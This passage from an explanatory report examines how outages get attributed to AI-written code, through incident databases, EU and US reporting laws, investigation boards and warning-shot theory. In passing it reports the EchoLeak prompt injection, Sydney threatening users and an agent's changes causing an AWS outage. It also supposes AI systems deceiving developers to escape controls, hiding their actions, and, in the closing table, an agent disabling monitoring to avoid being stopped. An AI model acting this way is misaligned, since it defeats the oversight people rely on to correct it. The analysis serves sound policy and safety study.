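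If AI wrote the fixes, the outages could involve AI-written code after all. The claims from Warner's office and The Washington Sun cover how the organisations found the flaws and how quickly they patched them, but not who or what wrote the patches. Forlini also raises questions about the people who approved the patches, such as whether an AI tool had overstated the danger or recommended many changes at once. If so, the engineers would have acted on bad AI advice, which is another of the four meanings.

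Headlines again simplified the claim. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) explains that the trouble came from updates meant to keep out future attackers. Someone who saw only the headline might conclude that an AI had broken the banks' software and call for stricter review of AI-written code, which would do little about a shortage of time to test security patches.

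Even if the patches caused the outages, finding the flaws may have been worth it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than letting it collapse. Judging AI's overall effect would require counting the break-ins that the patches prevented, which are even harder to observe than the causes of outages.

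Politicians have responded while the public still has only second-hand accounts of what the banks and the NSA told Congress. Stanciuc mentions a new bill in the House of Representatives that, like the senators' statements, cites how quickly AI finds flaws.

### Earlier failures blamed on AI code

People online had made guesses like Mullin's in 2025, when they blamed several failures on AI-written code without evidence of who had written the code. After the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, for example, some suspected AI-written code, and others thought the company had replaced too many engineers with AI.

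Amazon's analysis described the race condition mentioned earlier, in the system that manages network addresses for its DynamoDB database. One program, running late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second program then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. Amazon didn't say who had written either program, so its analysis doesn't rule out AI. But human programmers have long struggled with race conditions, and the people who blamed AI had no other evidence.

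Cloudflare had a larger outage on 18 November 2025, a few weeks before the one involving React. Its engineers at first wrongly suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The outage began when a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The program that read the file crashed because the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries.

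The line that crashed used a shortcut called `unwrap`, which stops a program when something unexpected happens. Programmers online mocked it as careless, and some guessed that an AI had written it. People use the same shortcut all the time, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the line. The file fed a machine-learning model that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, so an AI system was involved in the outage, but that had no bearing on who wrote the faulty code.

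The Tea case was a data breach, not an outage. Tea is an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. In July 2025 outsiders found about 72,000 of its users' images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents, in online storage that anyone could open. Many people blamed the breach on "vibe coding". Tea said the images came from an old storage system and belonged to users who had signed up before February 2024. The term "vibe coding" dates from February 2025, and the coding agents people had in mind were not in common use when Tea set up that system.

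The dates make the accusation unlikely, but they don't disprove it. ChatGPT and Copilot were both available before February 2024, and a developer could have copied a bad storage setting from either. Within days, reporters also learned of a second exposed database, which held more than a million private messages, some only about a week old. Tea's explanation about old storage therefore can't account for the whole breach, and why the company left the second database open needs a separate explanation.

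## Incident registers and duties to report

Others can learn from an outage publicly linked to AI only if they can find the case later. Two public registers collect AI accidents of every kind, from car crashes to invented legal citations, and rely mostly on what companies, courts and reporters have already made public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks and pricing insurance. A collection of examples is enough to prevent repeats and spot new risks, but insurers need to know how often accidents happen, so it matters how many the collection has missed.

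### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An event counts as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms counts as a hazard. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include an outage caused by AI-written code.

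The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how an event gets in:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
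3. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and type of harm from three of the articles.
5. The same model checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

The OECD's monitor processes about 1,000 events a day, and the OECD gives two figures for how many qualify daily, 10 and 30. It doesn't verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only some of the world's AI incidents.

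Counting articles gives extra weight to repeated claims. If one newspaper reports that AI caused an outage and four others rewrite the story, five articles support the label but all rely on one source. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a late correction may never be attached to the claim it corrects. Microsoft published its final report on the November outage eight days after the outage began, and L3Harris blamed router incompatibility 17 days after the ground stop.

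The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, following the 29 criteria in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. These submissions could add evidence from companies and victims that no newspaper has covered.

### Two entries in the monitor

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* covers the disputed Cost Explorer outage of December 2025. A language model wrote the entry, which classifies the outage as an AI malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure. The entry mentions that Amazon blamed user error, but treats the AI agent's actions as central.

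Several details in the entry are doubtful. It calls the changes made by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, "unauthorized", although according to both published accounts the permissions in place allowed them. It also links Kiro to at least two outages, whereas the Financial Times's sources connected the second with a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. The infrastructure that failed was a tool for tracking cloud bills, and it failed in one region.

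The evidence is much thinner in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*. According to the entry, a developer at a company that had strongly encouraged AI coding tools lost their job after deploying AI-generated code that caused a major failure. The entry relies on press coverage and names neither the company nor the tool. The story may well be true, but both sides have a reason to shift blame, the dismissed developer onto the tool and the employer that promoted it onto the developer. Outsiders can't check either account without the commit or a postmortem.

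The monitor again classed the failure as a disruption of critical infrastructure, this time because the start-up's own production system went down. By that standard, almost any company's outage would qualify. Because both cases have the same label, anyone counting entries will weight them equally, even though Amazon confirmed that an AI tool was involved and nobody has publicly confirmed anything about the start-up.

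### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether they are true, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Its human editors ask five questions before adding an incident. The table applies these questions to the invented renewal failure.

| Question | If the postmortem leaves out the chatbot | If it names the chatbot |
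|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes | Yes |
| Can editors identify an AI system? | No | Yes, even if the exact model is unknown |
| Did the AI help to produce the harm? | Nobody can tell | Probably |
| Was there harm beyond inconvenience? | Yes, if the failed orders cost the shop money | The same |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Only for the outage | Yes |

For the third question, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. This is the counterfactual test again, and the result depends on what the editor compares the case with. Using the hypothetical odds from earlier, the case passes if the comparison is Ana writing the line herself with the usual review, and fails if it is Ana writing it without review the night before a launch.

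Most outages would fail the fourth question. Under the guide, editors should exclude routine downtime unless there is evidence that it meaningfully affected people or organisations. That is sensible for a register of harm, but the database therefore can't be used to count outages from AI-written code, even those that companies openly admit. Survey results, such as the 81% of engineering leaders who reported an AI-linked incident, don't qualify either, because nobody can match them to particular events.

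The guide handles disputes more carefully than the OECD's automated labels do. If a company admits an event but disputes its cause, editors state the event directly and use words such as "allegedly" for the cause.

The guide also has a rule for repeated failures. Suppose one model gave the same faulty renewal line to ten shops. Editors could record the later failures as variants of the first, which would reveal the pattern, but only if they knew that the same model was involved each time. Otherwise, the guide recommends a looser link between related incidents. Searching by cause won't reliably find the pattern, because editors haven't applied any of the database's classification schemes to every entry, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

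### Laws that require a report

A law can require a company to give a regulator information that it would never give a journalist. But the main European and American reporting laws weren't designed for AI-written code, and the ones about AI mostly don't cover it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does an ordinary outage from AI-written code trigger it? | Does the report ask about AI authorship? |
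|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No | It asks about the AI system that failed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | No | Indirectly, under a draft code of practice |
| DORA, for EU financial firms | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Yes, if the outage is major | No |
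| NIS2, for EU essential services | Member states had to adopt it by 17 October 2024 | Yes, if the outage is significant | It asks for the likely root cause; national forms vary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The shop's renewal code isn't an AI system, even if an AI wrote it. A coding agent is an AI system, but the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and policing, not software development. The harm must also be severe. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", so an outage that engineers repair in six hours wouldn't qualify on that ground.

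Where the duty applies, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is affected. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule would be useful after a software outage, when engineers hurry to make changes.

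The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of Article 73. Because Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, it probably binds few companies until those rules apply.

The European Commission published draft guidance on the duty on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that the draft counts downtime as a possible malfunction, but this means downtime of the AI system itself. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* explains that the accompanying form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. A company whose ordinary software failed would have no AI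 system to enter on the form.

Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these companies asked for a description of the outputs that led to the incident. Source code is an output, so this comes closer than the other rules to requiring a report of whether AI wrote the code. But the model's maker would first have to learn that code from its model was involved. If anyone has that evidence, it is the shop, which has no duty to pass it on.

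DORA and NIS2 require companies to report serious outages whatever the cause. Under DORA, a bank with a major outage sends its regulator a first notice, an update and a final report with the root cause. The bank can classify the cause as a system failure, a process failure or human error, among other things, and a bug in AI-written code could fit any of these three. NIS2 requires energy companies, hospitals, cloud providers and others to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. Adding a question about AI to these forms would probably be the easiest way to collect data on who or what wrote the faulty code, because companies already have to investigate and report the outages. The public would see little of this data unless regulators released the totals.

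California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

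California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines a catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from particular kinds of dangerous model behaviour. A day-long email outage would fall far below these thresholds. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident.

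### Reporting involvement instead of cause

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has had a standing order on reporting crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They don't have to decide whether it contributed. The reports therefore include crashes in which the technology was irrelevant, such as those in which another driver hit the car from behind.

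A similar rule for software could require a company to report any outage above a certain size if one of these was true:

- AI wrote or edited any line of the faulty change.
- An AI agent ran commands on the affected system in the previous 24 hours.
- Someone acted on AI advice in making the change.
- The change was a fix for a flaw that AI had found.

Amazon would have had to report the Cost Explorer outage under the second condition and one of its March outages under the third, even if no one had determined whether the user or the AI was at fault. Microsoft would have had to say whether AI wrote any of its July update.

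The 30-second limit works for cars because driver assistance can't affect a crash long after someone switches it off. Code stays in place and can fail much later, as the renewal line did two years after Ana committed it. A longer window doesn't solve this, because it would also cover many outages that AI-written code didn't cause. If a team releases 40 changes a day and AI writes only 5.9% of them, there is a 91% chance that the team released at least one AI-written change in the day before any given outage. The first condition therefore has to refer to the faulty change, which engineers must find before they can tell whether the condition is met.

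A company may not know who or what wrote the code that failed. If it could avoid reporting by answering "unknown", it would have little reason to keep provenance records. A regulator could require a report in those cases too and list them separately in its statistics.

The harder problem is that where AI writes most of the code, most reports will meet the first condition even if AI-written changes are no riskier. A regulator would have to compare AI's share of the faulty changes, *q*, with its share of all changes, *s*. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the risk ratio:

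RR = [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]

Suppose companies report 1,000 outages, and AI wrote the faulty change in 840 of them.

| AI's share of all changes | Risk of an AI-written change relative to a human-written one |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 1.31 |
| 85% | 0.93 |

Depending on AI's share of all changes, the same 840 reports could mean that AI-written changes are more than twice as risky as human ones or slightly safer. A reporting rule would therefore also have to make companies measure that share, using the same method as for the faulty changes. The shares that companies publish now aren't comparable enough.

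Once AI writes nearly all changes, even a perfect record of which ones it wrote won't reliably show whether AI code is riskier than human code. When AI writes 99% of changes, 1,000 outages will include about ten human-written faults if AI is equally reliable and about six if AI is 1.75 times as risky. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. By then the form would need more specific questions, such as which model wrote the change.

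### What investigators need

A yes-or-no answer can show that AI was involved in an outage, but not what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to work out the cause. Its framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the final error to the conditions that made it likely. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds, illustrated here with the invented case of the deleted customer database.

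| Kind of cause | Possible cause of the deletion | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factor: how developers trained and built the agent | The software around the model let destructive commands through | Change logs and records from each component |
| Contextual factor: the task, tools and information | The request was vague, and the agent had administrator rights | The engineer's request and the tool's permissions |
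| Cognitive error: a failure to observe, understand, decide or act | The agent treated the database as disposable | The agent's written reasoning and its commands |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour. They don't assume that the agent thinks as people do or that its written reasoning is always accurate.

One recommendation is that an incident report include the exact model version, basic facts about the agent's tools and a redacted log. Companies would keep the sensitive material, including full logs and a record of the tools' state before, during and after the event, for investigators who ask for it. Investigators may also need to run the agent again under the same conditions, which is possible only if the company can still provide the same version.

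EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little information outsiders get today. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Better detection would address the first problem but wouldn't be enough to fix the second.

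Logs also have to be kept until an investigator needs them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some customers it kept none. Microsoft's July defect took more than three months to surface, and the Financial Times reported on Kiro two months after the outage. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent has access to riskier tools, and it would make sense to apply this to any agent that can change a live system. For AI-written code, an investigator also needs a link from the faulty commit to the session that produced it. Only some of the proposed provenance records would include that link.

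### An independent investigation board

Someone outside the company would need to be able to request these records. Ezell and colleagues call for confidential reporting channels and for governments to build the expertise to investigate causes, but they don't propose a new board. They note that regulators may lack that expertise, and that some findings must be public so that people can hold the investigators to account.

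The US National Transportation Safety Board is a model from transport. It can demand records, and it publishes a probable cause without deciding who should pay. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies and staff to be candid.

The United States briefly had something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but it investigated a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's Exchange Online. Microsoft had published a theory about how the attackers obtained a key. It told the board that this account was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Without an outside investigation, the wrong explanation might have stood for longer. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

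The EU's AI Office now has some of the powers such a board would need. Under the 2026 regulation, it can order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint independent experts. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. These powers cover systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include Claude Code and Codex. But the office can use its powers only to enforce the AI Act, so an outage at a shop that used one of these tools would not be enough to start an investigation.

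A board for software failures would also need to investigate a random sample of reported outages to measure AI's effect well. Findings from only the most famous outages might not apply to the rest. Suppose the board examined 100 randomly chosen outages and found that AI wrote the faulty change in 84, at companies where AI writes 75% of changes. AI-written changes would then be an estimated 1.75 times as likely as other changes to cause a reported outage, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.5. Examining 400 would narrow the interval to about 1.4 to 2.4, but each investigation would require access to a company's private commits and session logs.

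## Why an unattributed accident is a weaker warning

Investigations cost money and expose private records, so it matters how much the public benefits from them. People who worry about AI disasters hope that a small accident will prompt governments and companies to act before a large one. They call this a warning shot, meaning an AI accident serious and clear enough to change what people believe or do about AI risk before a worse one happens. A serious outage may not be clear enough to count if its cause stays in dispute.

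### Warning shots

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, set a demanding standard by requiring a warning shot to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. The example was an AI that tries to take over the world but only manages to take over North Korea. The person who posed the question thought this unlikely, because an AI too weak to succeed would probably be clever enough to wait.

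One respondent called the standard too high because even COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics. The respondent predicted many lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users, and expected these to convince most people that there was a serious problem.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that the default result of an AI disaster is "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a bad firmware update because an IT worker guessed that was the cause. Reporters write about ageing equipment. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the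 public has accepted another explanation or lost interest.

Elmore thinks an accident works as a warning only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Outages from AI-written code are hard to recognise quickly as AI accidents. Even if AI wrote the July update behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026, users saw only that their email had stopped.

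The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, goes further and calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users in 2023, some people were alarmed, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could easily patch. Gwern adds that people often treat a near miss as evidence of safety because nothing terrible happened.

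*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly complains that reports of AI systems lying or trying to escape in laboratory tests met with a "collective shrug". It argues that experts will never agree on what a single observation means, because developers have reasons to play down such evidence. "Never" is too strong for outages, because investigators can often tell from a session log what an agent did, even if people still disagree about how much it matters.

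All of these arguments come from people who already think AI is dangerous, and the hospital example is invented, so it isn't evidence. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* provides a useful contrast by citing Sputnik as an event that changed American institutions. Nobody had to investigate who launched the satellite in 1957, because the Soviet Union announced it and amateurs with radio receivers could hear it pass overhead.

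### Focusing events

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of how policy changes. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds power. When the streams join, a "window of opportunity" opens and advocates can push a policy through. A disaster can help open the window by forcing a problem onto the agenda, and Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event.

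In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could test it. In Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get.

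A big outage can meet this definition as an outage without meeting it as an AI accident, because the public learns at once that the service is down but may learn who or what wrote the code only months later, if ever. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that windows for policy change stay open only briefly, and that opponents of change can gain by slowing the debate until the alarm fades. An honest investigation can have the same effect. The official commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year afterwards and reported in 2004, after the Patriot Act had become law and the Department of Homeland Security had opened. The press first reported Kiro's part in the Cost Explorer outage two months after it happened.

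Faster attribution wouldn't necessarily make the lesson clear. Birkland once assumed that a focusing event clarifies the causes of a problem, but later doubted it. The September 11 hijackers carried simple weapons through airport checks and got through cockpit doors that didn't lock, yet the attacks revived proposals that went well beyond those two weaknesses, from bomb detection to security controls on airport staff. After school shootings, people variously blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of funding. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and increased funding for school security, both of which were within its power.

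The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage, although part of the fuel melted. Supporters of nuclear power presented it as a success because the backup systems had worked. A company could say the same about an AI-caused outage that its engineers fixed within an hour, and it might be right.

Three Mile Island is also a reason not to expect too much from accidents. According to research Birkland cites, the American civilian nuclear programme was in effect dead by 1974, before the accident that many people believe ended its growth. People looking back for successful warning shots will tend to credit the most memorable event for a change that was already happening.

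### Causal stories

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause, and the cause they accept determines who has to act. Deborah Stone set out this idea in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), arguing that a bad condition becomes a public problem only once people see it as "caused by human actions and amenable to human intervention". Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015) draws on a later book in which Stone adds that a causal story also assigns blame, identifies victims and gives somebody the standing to fix the problem.

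The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four kinds of cause: accidental, inadvertent, mechanical and intentional. The cause of the invented renewal failure, in which a chatbot's line of code crashed on 29 February, can be described in all four ways.

| Kind of cause | Story about the renewal failure | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A rare date happened to hit an old line of code | Nobody |
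| Inadvertent | Ana trusted a chatbot, and her team didn't test leap days | The shop |
| Mechanical | The chatbot produced the fault that its design made likely | The chatbot's developer |
| Intentional | Managers knew that review was too thin and cut it anyway to save money | A court or regulator |

Only the last of these needs a new fact, about what the managers knew, while the others select from the same events. If nobody mentions the chatbot, people can't tell the mechanical story, and they will probably see the outage as an accident or the result of the shop's own carelessness. Software has always had glitches, so people don't need a new explanation for one more. DeLeo and colleagues note that those responsible for a sudden event can shift the blame to chance by calling it unforeseeable.

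Competing explanations appear quickly when companies say little. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) linked the November outage to AI agents that write code faster than engineers can review it, about an hour before Microsoft had fully restored its service. Four days later, with banks and airlines also affected, *Is it AI?* (Nissen, 2026) observed that consumers had little information to judge by without more details from the companies.

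Attributing an accident to AI doesn't settle who should act, either. Forlini interviewed several technology specialists about the theory that hurried patches had caused some of the November outages. All of them accepted that AI was finding the flaws. Amit Shah of InstaLILY AI called the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins of WanAware blamed testing that still runs at human speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thought this was a necessary phase that would ease as organisations fixed the underlying flaws. Depending on which explanation it accepted, a company would change its approvals, speed up its tests or carry on as before.

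### How much a report should change a belief

The cost of poor attribution can be put as a calculation. Suppose AI causes 30% of serious outages if the technology is dangerous and 5% if it isn't. These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are invented. An observer starts out 20% confident that the technology is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a report on one outage. By Bayes' theorem:

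Odds after the report = odds before × (chance of such a report if AI is dangerous ÷ chance if it isn't)

If reports are always right about the cause, a report of an accident caused by AI is six times as likely in the dangerous case as otherwise (30% ÷ 5%). Such a report raises the odds of the dangerous case from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 60%.

Real reports miss some AI-caused outages and wrongly blame AI for others. Let *t* be the share of AI-caused outages in which the report names AI, and *f* the share of other outages in which it does so wrongly. The report then multiplies the odds by

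(0.30t + 0.70f) ÷ (0.05t + 0.95f)

With *t* at 90% and *f* at 2%, this is 0.284 ÷ 0.064, or about 4.4.

| Quality of attribution | *t* | *f* | A report naming AI multiplies the odds by | Belief rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 6 | 60% |
| Good | 90% | 2% | 4.4 | 53% |
| Poor | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Useless | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, reports name AI equally often whether or not it was the cause, so the observer learns nothing.

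Only the ratio of *t* to *f* affects how strong a warning a report gives. If companies named AI a tenth as often across the board, so that *t* fell from 90% to 9% and *f* from 2% to 0.2%, there would be a tenth as many reports naming AI, but each would still multiply the odds by 4.4. False attributions can weaken each report more than silence does. Starting from a *t* of 90% and an *f* of 2%, raising *f* by eight points to 10% lowers the multiplier to 2.4, while cutting *t* by 60 points to 30% lowers it only to 3.1.

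People who overestimate how reliably companies disclose AI's role in failures will also take far too much comfort from not hearing about it. Suppose ten outages pass and no report names AI. If attribution is good, an observer's estimate of the risk should fall from 20% to just under 2%. If attribution is poor, it should fall only to about 12%.

The report also has to state that AI made the difference, not just that it wrote the code. Where AI writes 75% of changes, its share of the faulty ones depends little on how reliable it is. For example, AI's changes might fail 1.7 times as often as people's, or equally often. Even a perfectly accurate report that AI wrote the faulty change would multiply the odds of the first possibility over the second by only 1.1.

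Better attribution has less effect on people who start out very sceptical. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong discussion, cites a study of AI sceptics who put the risk at 0.10%. They predicted that a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25%, which multiplies their odds by 2.5. Even a multiplier of 6 would raise it only to 0.6%. A real disaster might affect them more than they predicted. Still, the main obstacle for this group seems to be their starting belief, not the quality of the evidence about any one accident.

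### Learning without publicity

Public attribution matters less if the people who can fix the problem learn from private records, as engineers often do. After the sketch.dev outages, Bold Software gave its coding agent a clipboard. It could have done so without telling anyone, because its engineers knew that an agent had moved the faulty code. A company can't learn that kind of lesson if its internal postmortems leave out the AI, and other companies that use the same tool may have to learn it for themselves.

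Insurers have money at stake and see many companies' losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims in civil claims for harm. An insurer may not need to attribute any single outage to AI. Suppose it covers 1,000 online shops, half of which let coding agents release changes without review, and those 500 shops make 60 claims in a year while the rest make 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one year in 20, and shops that don't review an agent's work may be careless in other ways, so the insurer couldn't say that AI caused the extra claims. It could still charge the first group more, which would give those shops a reason to review more.

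This works best for small, frequent accidents, which soon give an insurer enough claims to compare. It doesn't work for a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also points out that insurance can reduce only accidental harm, since people can't buy cover for harm they cause on purpose.

The reply in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* describes a further limit of private learning. Developers may gradually eliminate every failure they can see, until the only ones left come from AI systems patient enough to hide what they are doing. Fixing visible faults is still worthwhile, but a fall in accidents would then be poor evidence that the remaining systems are safe.

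### Many small accidents

The weakness of each warning may not matter if there are hundreds of them. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that one-off events seldom open a policy window, and that experience of a problem has to accumulate first. Kingdon likewise thought that people may dismiss one disaster as a fluke but see a second soon afterwards as a trend.

The calculation supports this up to a point. Every outage adds a little evidence, whether or not the report names AI. If *q* is the share of reports that name AI when the technology is dangerous, and *r* the share when it isn't, the average gain per outage, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds, is

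q ln(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − r)]

Going from 20% to 95% confidence that the technology is dangerous means multiplying the odds by 76, a gain of 4.33 in natural log-odds. If it is dangerous, that takes about 13 outages with perfect attribution, 19 with good attribution and 380 with poor attribution. A country might well have 380 serious outages eventually, but the accident everyone wanted to prevent may come first.

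Even then, the observer must know how often reports wrongly blame AI. With poor attribution, reports blame AI for 16% of outages if the technology is dangerous and 11% if it isn't. But if the rate of false blame were about 15% instead of 10%, reports would blame AI for 16% of outages even if the technology were harmless. No number of further cases could separate the two explanations. Investigating a small random sample would help more, because it would measure the rate of false blame directly.

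The cases also have to appear in the same list. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incident collections with different definitions record different events. Some include near misses and others include events that only had the potential to cause harm, so adding their totals wouldn't show a trend.

Counting all serious outages avoids arguments about individual cases, but someone would still have to work out how much of any increase came from AI. If other causes produce 95 serious outages a year, a harmless technology brings the total to 100 and a dangerous one to about 136. Kingdon called such statistics indicators, and they can put a problem on the agenda even without a dramatic event. But the total could also rise because companies run more software or install more security patches.

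### Acting on the wrong cause

A false attribution can also prompt action that sometimes helps. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, it looked like the earlier bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, but investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank. Even so, Warnement cites Birkland's finding that the debates after both crashes made it easier to adopt new security measures quickly after September 11, because the ideas already existed.

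That is a good argument against dismissing every false alarm as a waste, but the benefit depended on luck. Some of the security ideas happened to be useful against the later attack. Searching luggage for bombs did nothing about fuel vapour, which aircraft designers already knew was a hazard.

The wrong remedy can make outages more common. Suppose a company blames its coding agent for a failure caused by overloaded servers, and bans the agent. If the agent was slightly more reliable than the staff, the company will now make more faulty changes, and its servers will still be overloaded. False blame also raises *f*, so fewer people will believe the next report that correctly attributes a failure to AI.

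Even when people know what caused a disaster, their response may not be sensible. Everyone knew who had carried out the September 11 attacks, yet Birkland describes the Patriot Act as a collection of measures that many on the American right had wanted for years. Advocates on every side of the AI debate also have policies ready, and are likely to present the next accident as a reason to adopt them.

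### Reliability, dependence and loss of control

Someone mainly concerned about AI systems that pursue their own goals might not care whether anyone traces a leap-year bug to a chatbot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, in which nobody realises that harm will follow, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It mentions the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen, and says a misplaced character could cause the same kind of accident in AI. Nobody would take the missing hyphen as evidence of misalignment.

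Outages can carry at least three different warnings about AI, and each needs different evidence.

| Warning | Invented outage that would support it | What investigators have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI is unreliable | A chatbot's line of code crashes on 29 February | A person's version would probably have worked |
| People depend too much on AI | A simple fault takes two days to repair because nobody has ever read the code | Engineers could have repaired it sooner if they had understood the code |
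| People are losing control of AI | An agent switches off monitoring so that nobody can stop its task | The agent did this to avoid being stopped |

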